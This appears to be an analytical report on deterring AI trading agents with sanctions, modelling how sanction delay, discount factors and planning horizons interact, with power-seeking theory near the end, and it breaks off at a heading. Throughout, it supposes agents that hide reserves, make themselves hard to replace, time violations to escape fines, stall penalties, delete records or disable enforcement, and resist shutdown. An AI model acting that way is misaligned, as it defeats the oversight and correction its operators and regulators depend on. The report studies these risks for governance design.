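# Matching sanction delay to an AI agent's planning horizon

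## How threatened punishment works, and what it requires of an agent

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty for it. Stock exchanges, tax offices and criminal courts all depend on it to some degree, and legal scholars have asked whether it could also restrain AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Punishment can also prevent harm in other ways. Prison keeps offenders away from the public, which criminologists call incapacitation, and being punished may change how offenders behave afterwards. The counterparts for an AI agent would be switching it off and retraining it. Unlike a threat, both can work on an agent that never looks ahead.

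Theories of deterrence start from three properties of punishment, which Nagin defines in *Deterrence*. Certainty is the probability of a sanction given the offense, severity is how onerous the sanction is, and celerity, or immediacy, is the time between the offense and its punishment. Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, wanted punishment to be prompt because a short interval links crime and punishment in the mind, so that the thought of the gain immediately brings up the thought of the penalty. Researchers have studied celerity much less than certainty and severity. Nagin attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring celerity and partly to an ambiguity in the theory, because anyone gains by putting off a fine, but a person may rationally want to get a non-monetary punishment over with.

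Take an AI agent that buys and sells shares for a firm. It could break a market rule by placing large orders that it intends to cancel, which would move the price in its favor. Suppose the trick earns 10 (in thousands of dollars), and the exchange detects it half the time and then imposes a fine of 30. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated this kind of choice like any other economic choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility that the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of the offense is

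EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offense, f the punishment in money terms, and U the utility of a given sum. If the agent values every dollar alike, the trick is worth 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the agent does better to leave it alone. Such an agent would not react if the exchange halved its detection rate and doubled the fine. Actual offenders seem to respond more to certainty than to severity, which on Becker's account means that they like risk.

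Becker's formula has no term for when the fine is due. For an agent that plans only a short way ahead, that date may matter more than any of the terms the formula does include.

### How far ahead an agent looks

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the discount factor γ sets how much future outcomes count. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies an outcome's value by γ once for each step the outcome lies in the future. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard objective as a sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The sanction delay, d, is the number of the agent's decision steps between the violation and the penalty.

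Suppose the trading agent makes one decision a day and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. An expected fine of 15 that arrives ten days after the violation then counts for only about 5.2 when the agent decides. The gain of 10 is larger, so the agent breaks the rule. Either a more patient agent or a faster fine would restore deterrence, and within limits one can substitute for the other. With γ at 0.99, the same fine after ten days counts for about 13.6. With γ still at 0.9 but the fine imposed the next day, it counts for 13.5.

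The delay is measured in steps, which matters because an agent that makes a decision every second takes 23,400 steps in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. If it discounts by the step, even a fine imposed the next morning, which is very fast by legal standards, is remote.

The planning horizon, H, is how far ahead outcomes affect the agent's present choice. With a discount factor γ, the horizon has no sharp cutoff, but a common rule of thumb is 1/(1 − γ), which gives ten steps for a γ of 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention an interpretation of this discounting in which the agent behaves as if it had a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and did not care about anything after its death.

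Unlike a discounting agent, an agent with a hard cut-off gives full weight to everything inside its horizon and none to anything beyond it. If the trading agent has a cut-off of five days, a fine on the third day counts in full, while a fine on the eighth day has no effect, however large. A regulator can make up for slowness with severity when the agent discounts, but not when the sanction falls beyond a hard cut-off. The same difference applies to distant rewards. At a γ of 0.9, a payoff a hundred days away is worth pursuing if it is at least about 38,000 times its cost today, whereas an agent with a five-day cut-off would ignore it at any size.

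A cut-off can be fixed or can move. In a fixed episode, nothing after a set end counts. Suppose the firm scores the agent on its profit over a quarter of 60 trading days, and fines take three days to arrive. The agent's horizon shrinks from 60 days to one, and if it uses the trick on any of the last three days, the fine arrives too late to count. Pardo and colleagues built a small example of this problem. Their agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump to another state for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step until the episode ends. An agent that knows how much time is left waits until the final step and then jumps, while one that doesn't know does best never to jump. Hiding the time left would therefore remove the incentive, though it is hard to see how one would hide the end of the quarter from a program that trades shares.

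A moving horizon always extends the same number of steps ahead of the present, so there is no last day. A five-day moving horizon covers the three-day fine all year round, but the agent may keep changing its plans. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts rewards over only two steps and can collect a reward that grows a little each time it waits. At every step it plans to collect on the next one, so it never collects. Extending a result by the economist Strotz, they show that among discounting rules that move forward with the agent, only geometric discounting (a constant γ) prevents such changes of plan in every environment. They think serious cases are rare in practice, at least among game-playing programs, many of which search to a fixed depth.

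### The requirements for deterrence

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that legal incentives can work even on AI agents that nobody trained to respect the law, as long as the sanction actually hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while operating. They do not claim that the agents are conscious. A program that already reroutes its work when a tool is slow or expensive can respond to a fine in the same way.

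Their conditions leave the timing implicit. With timing included, the agent must foresee the sanction, count it as a loss, expect to bear it itself, and give weight to a loss that far in the future.

To foresee a fine, the trading agent must know the rule and roughly estimate the odds of being fined. If it believes the exchange never looks at cancelled orders, its p is close to zero and the size of the fine is irrelevant.

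Whether a fine is a loss to an agent depends on what the agent pursues. The fine is a loss if the firm rewards the agent for profit net of penalties, but not if it rewards the agent for the number of completed trades. This requirement can go unmet even when the agent can see the sanction. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes one agent in a simulated society of language-model agents that received 54 of the 57 sanctions in a study and kept offending.

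For a threat to deter, the right agent must bear the sanction, a requirement that is mostly trivial for people. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will deter her. If the twins are content so long as either succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. A penalty on one copy of the trading agent deters the others only if they share its fate or its goals in the right way, and a fine that arrives after the firm has replaced the agent may have no deterrent effect.

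Arbel and colleagues accept that it is often right to fine the firm and leave the agent out of it, but they point out that owners cannot predict or check every decision without losing much of the benefit of having an agent. They would let AI agents run a new kind of company that holds its own assets, so that there is something to take away as a penalty. Kolt (2025) is less hopeful, warning in *Governing AI Agents* that the standard tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

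The timing requirement is the easiest to overlook. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. An agent that takes this literally has a task with an end date. It may know that a regulator could impose a penalty next year, and that the penalty would be large and would come out of its own account. But the threat won't deter the agent if nothing after the deadline affects its choice.

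### Being able to plan ahead and caring about what comes later

An agent's "horizon" can mean how far ahead it can plan or how far ahead it cares, which are separate things. Here it means how far ahead the agent cares, and "caring" about an outcome means only that the outcome changes what the agent does. The trading agent might write an excellent ten-year strategy for a client while basing its own choices on today's profit alone. Another agent might give full weight to next year's outcomes but forecast too poorly to do anything about them.

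Most measurements of AI progress concern ability. Arbel and colleagues cite work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on the length of the tasks that agents complete with 50% reliability. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and later data suggested every four. We can use these measurements to estimate how long a plan an agent could carry out, but not whether it gives any weight to a fine that arrives after its task is over.

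*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models play repeated games in which they chose whether to cooperate with an opponent and wrote down their reasons. Google's Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% of its reasons. OpenAI's model mentioned it less often and still cooperated in 508 of the 558 cases where it did, which served it badly when the games were likely to end soon. OpenAI's model could recognize that little time was left without giving that fact much weight in its choice. Written reasons are an imperfect guide to what drives a model's choices, so I would not rely much on the exact percentages.

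A sanction deters only if both kinds of reach extend to it. The same condition applies to any other distant outcome, which creates a problem.

### The dilemma, and two designs that try to escape it

Suppose the firm makes its agent patient enough to heed a fine that a court will impose in a year. The same patience gives the agent reason to care about its own position in a year's time, and so to consider long plans, which require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit only after many steps, T. For example, it might spend months building up secret reserves or making itself hard to replace, so that no one can later restrict its trading.

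Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

Patience can also make an agent easier to deter, because a far-sighted agent that gets on well with its owners has more future income to lose. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes this effect in its model, where the value of lasting cooperation rises with the discount factor and falls with the risk of shutdown. A preference for resources can help too, since, as Arbel and colleagues note, an agent that needs money and computing power can be fined. But the patience and need for resources that create this leverage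 also create the danger, and the leverage may not always outweigh it.

One design shortens the delay. The exchange might check orders automatically and freeze the agent's account within minutes, whereas a court would take a year to act. An agent would then need very little foresight to be deterrable, that is, to refrain from the violation because it expects the sanction. But with speed alone, an agent that is already far-sighted will avoid the violations that are punished quickly and still pursue its long-term plan, as long as the plan involves no violation that the exchange can detect quickly.

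The other design limits the agent's horizon through a low discount factor, a short episode or a moving cut-off. This is easy to specify in the formal models, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that discounting gives whoever controls the agent "an explicit way to adjust the myopia of the agent". It is much less clear whether a language model has any such setting. Limiting the horizon also makes the agent less useful, since, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes, for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. And if courts are slow, threats won't deter a short-sighted agent, because the punishment would fall beyond its horizon.

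Prompt sanctions and a short planning horizon are worth combining because each covers a gap in the other. Prompt sanctions can deter an agent even if its horizon is short, and a short horizon removes the appeal of long plans that prompt sanctions would not deter. The horizon should extend past the fine but end before a long plan would benefit the agent. The range of horizons or discount factors that achieve this is called the window, and it may be empty. For example, if the fine arrives after two years and hidden reserves become useful after one, any hard cut-off late enough for the agent to consider the fine is also late enough for it to want the reserves.

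## When an agent can heed a sanction without pursuing long plans

Whether the window is empty depends mainly on how costly the sanction is relative to the violation, how soon it arrives, and how much the long plan pays for each step of waiting. The model below, which was made for this report and not taken from the literature, quantifies these effects. It is deliberately simple, with one kind of violation, one long plan, and an agent that values every dollar equally.

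### The window for an agent that discounts

A violation brings the agent a gain g at once. With probability p it also brings a sanction S, d steps later. The agent refrains if the discounted expected sanction is larger than the gain:

γ^d × p × S > g

The long plan costs c now and pays B after T steps. The agent declines it if the discounted payoff is smaller than the cost:

γ^T × B < c

Deterrence therefore needs a γ above (g/pS)^(1/d), and declining the plan needs a γ below (c/B)^(1/T). There is room between these limits only if

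ln(pS/g)/d > ln(B/c)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Both sides of the inequality are growth rates per step and can be thought of as interest rates. The violation is like a loan, which gives the agent money now but makes it repay more later, and the long plan is like an investment. A very impatient agent takes even expensive loans and passes up good investments, while a very patient one does the reverse. The window exists if the loan's rate is higher than the investment's, because an agent can then be patient enough to refuse the loan but too impatient to invest.

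Take the trading agent again, with one decision a day. Its trick still earns 10 and the exchange still detects it half the time, but the fine is now 40 and arrives after ten days. The agent could also spend 10 today on a hidden reserve that will be worth 1,000 to it in a hundred days. The loan costs about 7.2% a day and the investment earns about 4.7%, so there is a window, from a γ of 0.933 to one of 0.955. Changing the delay, the fine or the plan's payoff gives the following results:

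| Delay d | Fine S | Plan's payoff B | Heeds the fine if γ is above | Declines the plan if γ is below | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.955 | open |
| 2 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.707 | 0.955 | open |
| 20 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.966 | 0.955 | empty |
| 20 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.861 | 0.955 | open |
| 10 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 0.933 | 0.891 | empty |

Rearranging the inequality gives B/c < (pS/g)^(T/d). Shortening the delay has a large effect because the delay is in the exponent, while the size of the fine is in the base. With a twenty-day delay, the window stays open as long as B/c is below 32. The limit rises to 1,024 with a ten-day delay and to about a quadrillion with a two-day delay. A higher limit is useful because nobody is likely to have a good estimate of B, which is what an agent would gain by escaping all later control.

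A larger fine can make up for a longer delay, but the fine needed rises quickly. To keep the window open in this example, the fine has to exceed about 32 at a delay of ten days, 50 at twenty, 200 at fifty and 2,000 at a hundred. If the agent owns only 150, no fine can take more than that, so the window closes once the delay passes about 43 days.

Real agents can choose among many violations and many plans, and the window has to hold for all of them. The plan with the highest return per step sets the upper limit, and it need not be the longest or the most ambitious. A plan that costs 10 and pays 40 after twenty days earns the same 7.2% a day that the loan costs, so it closes the window by itself. A designer who considered only the hundred-day reserve would miss it. The limit also rules out legitimate projects. An agent inside the window would refuse to spend 10 on research that brings in 50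 after sixty days, a return most firms would be very happy with.

The model also assumes that the exchange never fines an innocent agent. If it fines a compliant agent with probability 0.2, breaking the rule raises the expected fine by only 12. A ten-day delay then deters only agents with γ above 0.982, so the window is empty. With a two-day delay and the same error rate, the window runs from 0.913 to 0.955. A fast exchange can therefore tolerate some mistakes that a slow one cannot, though hurried checks presumably produce more of them.

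### Fines, bans and the economics of punishment

For a one-off fine, p and S remain interchangeable. But a trading ban or a prison term becomes more severe by lasting longer, and a discounting agent gives the extra time the least weight because it comes at the end.

Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, examined how discounting affects deterrence by prison. In one example, a person faces a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence, each year in prison has a disutility of 10, and the person discounts at 25% a year. The expected disutility, discounted to the present, is 22.32. A 20% longer sentence raises the expected disutility to 23.28, while a 20% increase in the chance of the original sentence raises it to 26.78. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if offenders discount more steeply than society does, the best policy may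 combine less than the maximum sentence with a higher chance of capture.

The strength of the effect depends on γ. If every year is equally unpleasant, doubling a sentence of L years increases its discounted severity by a fraction γ^L. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, estimated γ from Italy's 2006 mass pardon, which released more than 20,000 prisoners. Those who reoffended generally had to serve the pardoned remainder on top of any new sentence, so people with the same original sentence faced different penalties for the same future crime. Mastrobuoni and Rivers inferred an average γ of 0.74 a year from how reoffending fell as the penalty grew. At that value, doubling a five-year sentence increases its discounted severity by 22%, and doubling a ten-year sentence increases it by 5%.

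The same arithmetic limits how well a ban can deter the trading agent. Let γ be 0.945, near the middle of the original window, and let each day of a ban cost the agent 4. If the ban begins ten days after the violation, a ten-day ban is too short to deter the agent, because its expected cost is 8.9 and the gain is 10, but a twenty-day ban is long enough. If the ban begins more than 22 days after the violation, even a permanent one fails. A harsher sanction can therefore make up for any delay only if the exchange can impose a lump-sum fine of any size.

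It also matters whether the offender faces any consequence immediately. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2017) extends Becker's model to a person who repeatedly decides whether to offend, and *Dynamic Perspectives on Crime* (McCrary, 2009) explains how the model works. Each day the person meets one criminal opportunity of random value and takes it if the value exceeds a threshold. Arrest leads to immediate detention for a random number of days. As the person's discount factor approaches zero, longer sentences lose their effect, but a higher chance of arrest still deters because the first day of detention begins at once. McCrary notes in a footnote that if detention instead begins one period after arrest, neither longer sentences nor more policing has any effect on such a person.

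The window model behaves the same way. At a delay of zero, any agent refrains as long as pS exceeds g, however heavily it discounts the future. At a delay of one step, the trading agent needs a γ above 0.5 to refrain. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train an AI system only on the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to a γ of 0. If an agent's own choices also had a γ of 0, only a sanction that arrived within the same step could influence them.

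McCrary's version also shows why good behavior can be misleading. Someone in detention misses any criminal opportunities that arise in the meantime, so the prospect of better opportunities later can reduce crime now. In McCrary's extreme case, a person abstains almost all their life to stay free for one extremely lucrative crime that may never come along. A patient trading agent might similarly keep a spotless record because a ban would spoil a larger scheme. It would be hard to tell apart from an agent inside the window, which heeds the sanction but doesn't pursue long plans.

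The delay can also depend on what the offender does. *Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) models an offender who shortens the expected time until detection by committing crimes more often. Davis finds that raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever the offender's attitude to risk. If detection depends on chance each day, some fines come early and others late, and a discounting agent gives them more weight on average than it would if every fine came after the average delay. Suppose a fine has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each day until it arrives. It takes ten days on average, and an agent with a γ of 0.945 gives it 63% of its full weight, compared with 57% for a fine that always takes exactly ten days.

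It is still unclear how well such models describe people. Lee and McCrary found that offending in Florida fell by only about 2% when young people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties, which suggests very short horizons. Yet McCrary notes that several other models of crime assume or estimate annual discount factors between 0.95 and 0.99. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) found no sign that discounting affected how drivers in a Czech town responded to late speeding tickets. But at an annual γ of 0.74, a three-month delay reduces the weight of a fine by only about 7%, so any effect would probably be small.

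### A hard cut-off

The conditions are much easier to satisfy for an agent with a hard cut-off at H steps. It heeds the fine if pS exceeds g and the fine arrives within H steps, and it declines the reserve if the payoff lies beyond H. With a ten-day fine and a hundred-day plan, any H from 10 to 99 meets both timing conditions, whatever the reserve pays. The discounting agent's window corresponds to horizons of only 15 to 22 days, using the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ).

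But if H is 15 and the fine arrives after 20 days, a fine of 400 deters no better than one of 40, whereas the larger fine reopened the window for the discounting agent. A designer who knows how long the courts take but doesn't know what a long plan might be worth would prefer a cut-off. Discounting is the safer choice if the delay is uncertain and the stakes are modest.

The cut-off also protects only against plans that bring in nothing early on. Suppose the reserve brings in 1 a day from the first day, on top of the 1,000 at the end. An agent with a twelve-day cut-off counts 12 against a cost of 10 and starts the plan for the early income alone. If its horizon moves forward each day, the 1,000 falls within it after 88 days and begins to influence the agent's choices too. Much the same could happen if the firm told the agent to build up a reserve for an innocent purpose.

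Other forms of discounting can do worse than geometric discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, which Lattimore and Hutter mention as one explanation for why people change their plans, gives an outcome t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where κ measures impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and then very slowly. In the original example, the agent heeds the fine if κ is below 0.1 and declines the reserve if κ is above 0.99, so no value of κ comes close to meeting both conditions. A two-day fine would still leave the window empty, and a one-day fine would barely open it. An agent that discounted as people seem to would therefore be much harder to place inside a window than one with a constant γ.

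### The end of an episode

If fines arrive d days after a violation, then in a fixed episode of H days, those for violations in the last d days come too late to count, and the exchange's threat works on only a share 1 − d/H of the days. With a ten-day delay, covering 95% of the days requires a 200-day episode, which is long enough for a hundred-day plan. If the firm keeps the episode under a hundred days to rule out that plan, the threat covers at most about 90% of the days. Covering 95% while ruling out the plan requires a delay of less than five days.

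Even the 95% figure overstates how safe the design is. An agent that can choose when to break the rule will do so on the days when it loses nothing by it. Pardo and colleagues' agent similarly waited until the last step to jump.

Agents can learn this in training without being told. Pardo and colleagues also placed a simple learning program in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20, and ended each episode after three steps. A version given the time remaining learned to head for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay where it was. A version without that information headed for the goal even when it could not get there in time. An agent could learn in much the same way which fines will arrive too late to matter.

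The firm can close the gap by keeping the accounts open after trading stops. It could let the agent trade for 80 days and settle the accounts on day 90, much as some employers hold back part of a trader's bonus. Every fine would then arrive before the settlement, but the reserve would still pay off too late to matter to the agent. This works only if the agent's goals end with the settlement and nobody replaces the agent before then.

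Another possibility is to make the end of the episode unpredictable. Suppose there is a 5.5% chance each day that the episode ends for good. An agent that otherwise treats all days alike will then behave as if its γ were 0.945, which is inside the window, and it never faces a last day that it can plan around. This requires the agent to believe that the end is random.

### Moving horizons and the incentive to stall

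A moving horizon always extends the same number of days ahead, so it doesn't shrink and leave the agent with last days to exploit. A twelve-day moving horizon always covers a ten-day fine but never reaches the hundred-day reserve from its starting point. The drawback is the inconsistency described earlier, which *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids by giving its agents a fixed lifetime.

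The inconsistency gives the agent a reason to delay a sanction. Suppose the agent can file an objection that postpones the fine by three days, from day 10 to day 13. The fine then falls just beyond the twelve-day horizon, so the agent stops counting an expected loss of 20 and would pay almost that much for the postponement. The violation is profitable if the agent can count on the objection in advance and the objection costs less than 10.

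The next day the fine is twelve days away again and back within the horizon, so the agent prefers to postpone it again. If it pays 3 for every extra day, within a week it will have spent more than the expected fine, and it will still face the fine. The agent keeps putting off a loss, just as the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example keeps putting off its reward.

For a discounting agent with a γ of 0.945, the three-day postponement saves only about 1.8. This is a much weaker incentive, but it can still do harm. Without a postponement, the discounted fine exceeds the gain by only about 1.4, so a postponement that costs less than about 0.4 would make the violation worthwhile. The exchange can prevent this by charging interest. If the fine grows by at least 5.8% for each day of delay, the agent gains nothing by stalling. No interest rate works on an agent with a hard cut-off, so the exchange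 would have to collect the money before hearing the objection.

A moving horizon also might not stay at the length the designer chose. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a paper on investment decisions, observes that anyone who takes tomorrow's choices into account has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is a day later than today's. They might as well use that longer horizon today, and repeating this reasoning pushes the horizon into the distant future.

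The argument is not conclusive, since an agent can predict what it will care about tomorrow without caring about it today. Still, an agent that is good at predicting its own choices might come to act as if its horizon were much longer than twelve days, which would make the reserve attractive again.

### Cooperation when cheating comes to light late

Delay has much the same effect when participants punish each other instead of relying on an exchange or court. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. They play repeatedly, and each permanently stops cooperating once it learns that the other has defected.

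If a defection takes k rounds to come to light, the defector gets 5 for k rounds and 1 from then on, instead of a steady 3. Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − γ^k) + 1 × γ^k

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5^(1/k). The players need a γ of at least 0.5 if they find out after one round, 0.707 after two and 0.933 after ten. These match the lower limits for the trading agent, whose expected fine is twice its gain.

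In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive the same threshold for two firms that keep prices high without agreeing to do so. A firm that undercuts its rival captures the whole market until the rival can change its price, and a price war then wipes out both firms' profits. If prices stay fixed for k periods at a time, the firms can sustain high prices only if their discount factor is at least 0.5^(1/k).

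Quick punishment is good only if it enforces the right rules. When firms collude, the public benefits if they are slow to punish a firm that undercuts the others. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the American government buying vaccines in bulk. This makes auctions larger and less frequent, so a supplier gains more by undercutting its rivals, and the rivals have to wait longer to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues add that even detailed data on rivals' prices may not help firms collude if the data come out late. By the same logic, trading agents that can react to each other within seconds may find it easier to keep prices high together.

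Delay is a problem only for players with limited patience. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the classic result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation to games where information arrives late. When news is at most K periods late, the paper splits the game into K + 1 interleaved games, and players return to each one only after the news from its previous round has arrived. Each of these games behaves like the original game without delay but with a smaller discount factor. The result is reassuring only for very patient players, and a designer who shortens an agent's horizon deliberately makes it impatient.

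*Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) gives a case in which delay does limited damage. In a three-player version of the dilemma, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/3 if everyone sees every move immediately, and at least 0.414 if two of the players see each other's moves one round late. However long the delay, the requirement never exceeds 0.5, provided at least one other player sees each move immediately. That player stops cooperating as soon as someone defects, so the defector loses part of the gain long before the full punishment begins.

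A sanction could work the same way if a small part of it arrived early. Suppose the exchange imposes a provisional penalty on the trading agent the day after the violation, with an expected cost of 6, and the main fine follows on day 10 as before. The lowest γ at which the agent refrains then falls from 0.933 to about 0.867. The early penalty would not deter the agent on its own, and the courts would not have to act any faster.

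### Plans that stop the sanction from arriving

In the cases so far, the agent could escape a fine only by luck, or put it off for a while. A capable agent might also delete the exchange's records, move its money out of reach, or take control of the system that imposes fines.

Limiting the horizon does not prevent this, because the benefit of such a plan is avoiding the fine, which the designer has placed within the horizon. Suppose the agent has a γ of 0.945 and knows a method that prevents the fine 80% of the time. The discounted expected fine drops from about 11.4 to 2.3, so the violation is worthwhile if the method costs less than about 7.7. The same agent still refuses to spend 10 on a reserve that pays 1,000 after a hundred days.

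Permanently disabling enforcement is worth much more. If the agent could do so within five days and then use its trick every day, this would be worth up to about 137 to it at a γ of 0.945. With a hard cut-off of twelve days, it would be worth up to 80, because the agent's horizon would include eight days of unpunished violations. Attacking the sanction is therefore another investment, with a return high enough to close almost any window. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that longer tasks give agents an opportunity to tamper with the tools people use to oversee them.

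A shorter delay helps if the agent breaks the rule first and then tries to prevent the fine. If prevention takes m steps, a fine that arrives in fewer than m steps comes before the agent has finished. But if the agent disables enforcement before its first violation, the exchange has no violation to fine until enforcement has stopped working. The exchange would have to detect the tampering itself and penalize it within m steps, through a system that the tampering does not affect. The smallest possible m depends on the agent's skill and access, and it may shrink as agents improve, even if their horizons are short.

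## Theory on short horizons, power-seeking and risk

The window relies on the assumption that an agent with a shorter horizon is less ambitious. The agent that disables enforcement within five days casts some doubt on this. Mathematical work on power-seeking allows a more general test, because some of its theorems cover every discount factor and others cover only very far-sighted agents.

### Power as a range of options

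In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state.

Their small example has eight states. From the start, the agent can switch itself off, go through a door on the left, or go through one on the right. Being off is permanent. The left door leads to two states, here called L1 and L2. The agent can move between them and can stay in L1 indefinitely, but it has to leave L2 after one step. The right door leads to R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either. It can never go back through a door.

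The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over goals. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

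Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, one such number is 1/2, and the larger of two is 2/3. An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent at R1 can settle in the better of two states, so its power is 2/3. An agent at L1 can be in L2 only every other step, even if L2 is better, so its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
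|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Being off gives the agent the least power at every discount factor γ, so even a very impatient agent benefits from having options if they are one step away. Impatience makes only later differences negligible. For example, L1 and R1 tie when γ is near 0 because each offers two possible next states, and having to leave L2 afterward hardly matters.

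### Which results need a far-sighted agent

Power depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal is to be off, an agent has the most power when it is off. Turner and colleagues therefore take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. In their sense, one action tends to be better than another if it is better in at least as many of these assignments as it is worse.

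Going right tends to be better than going left, because the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus the option of staying in R2. Whenever left is strictly better, swapping the rewards of the two doors, along with the rewards behind them, makes right better. Right is therefore better under at least as many reward assignments as left. This holds for every γ from 0 to 1, which seems to count against the hope that a short horizon limits ambition.

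But the count gives only the direction of the tendency, not its size. With random rewards between 0 and 1, right beats left in half of all cases at a γ of 0, because the agent compares only the rewards of the two doors themselves. The share rises to about 50.2% at a γ of 0.1 and about 60% as γ approaches 1. So the tendency never reverses in this example, but a short horizon can make it negligible.

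The main results on shutdown apply to agents that maximize their long-run average reward, which is how Turner and colleagues treat a γ of 1. They prove that such agents, given enough alternatives, tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. Being off is such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favor staying alive, even without the game's usual score.

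Turner and colleagues also prove that power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly gains power when γ is 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. They conjecture that when γ is this close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The result for any discount factor does not cover shutdown, even in the small example, although Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as if it did. If six of the eight states give a reward of 1 and the other two give nothing, there are 28 possible arrangements. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, switching off is optimal and going left is not in 11 of them, while the reverse is true in only 5. This is because an agent that goes left has to pass through a door that may give no reward, whereas an off state with a reward of 1 gives it immediately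 and forever. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward ignores the door, so the counts are equal, at 6 each. When switching off is compared with going right in the same way, the counts are 7 for switching off and 6 for going right for the discounting agent, and 1 and 7 for the long-run-average agent.

The example is artificial, but it supports the idea behind limiting an agent's horizon. Resistance to shutdown follows much more reliably from the theory when the agent is very patient.

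### Short-term power

A less patient agent may still seek power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that greedier optimal policies might accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted ones might accumulate long-term power. At a γ of 0, if each action has only one possible result and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the states with the most power are those with the most possible next states. At a γ of 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot expect any action to increase its power, because it can already reach every state it will ever reach and delay doesn't reduce the value of rewards.

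Suppose the trading agent can take one of two licenses. License A lets it choose among three markets tomorrow, but afterward it ends up in the same market whichever it chose. License B gives it no choice tomorrow, but lets it settle in any of ten markets from the day after that. With random rewards as before, A gives a power of 0.75(1 − γ) + 0.5γ and B gives 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.91γ. An agent with a γ below about 0.38 has more power with A, and a more patient agent has more with B.

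The window in the trading example ran from a γ of 0.933 to 0.955. At 0.945, B has far more power, 0.89 against 0.51. An agent with this γ refuses the hundred-day reserve, but it discounts anything it can get in two days only slightly. A designer would have to ask what the agent could gain within its horizon, such as passwords, computing time or access to the exchange's records.

Easily reversed moves also matter more to an impatient agent. If an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step, Turner and colleagues prove that the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. The limit is 1% of the range at a γ of 0.99 and 50% at a γ of 0.5. A patient agent hardly cares which state it is in, because it can move later, but an impatient one may care a good deal about getting access now rather than a step later.

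Turner presents the contrast between short-term and long-term power as a possibility. The results at the two extremes describe which states have power, but an optimal agent does not always go to the states with the most power. Seeking power is sometimes a detour, and an agent may also give up power to get what it wants, as people earn money to spend it.

### Objections to the theorems

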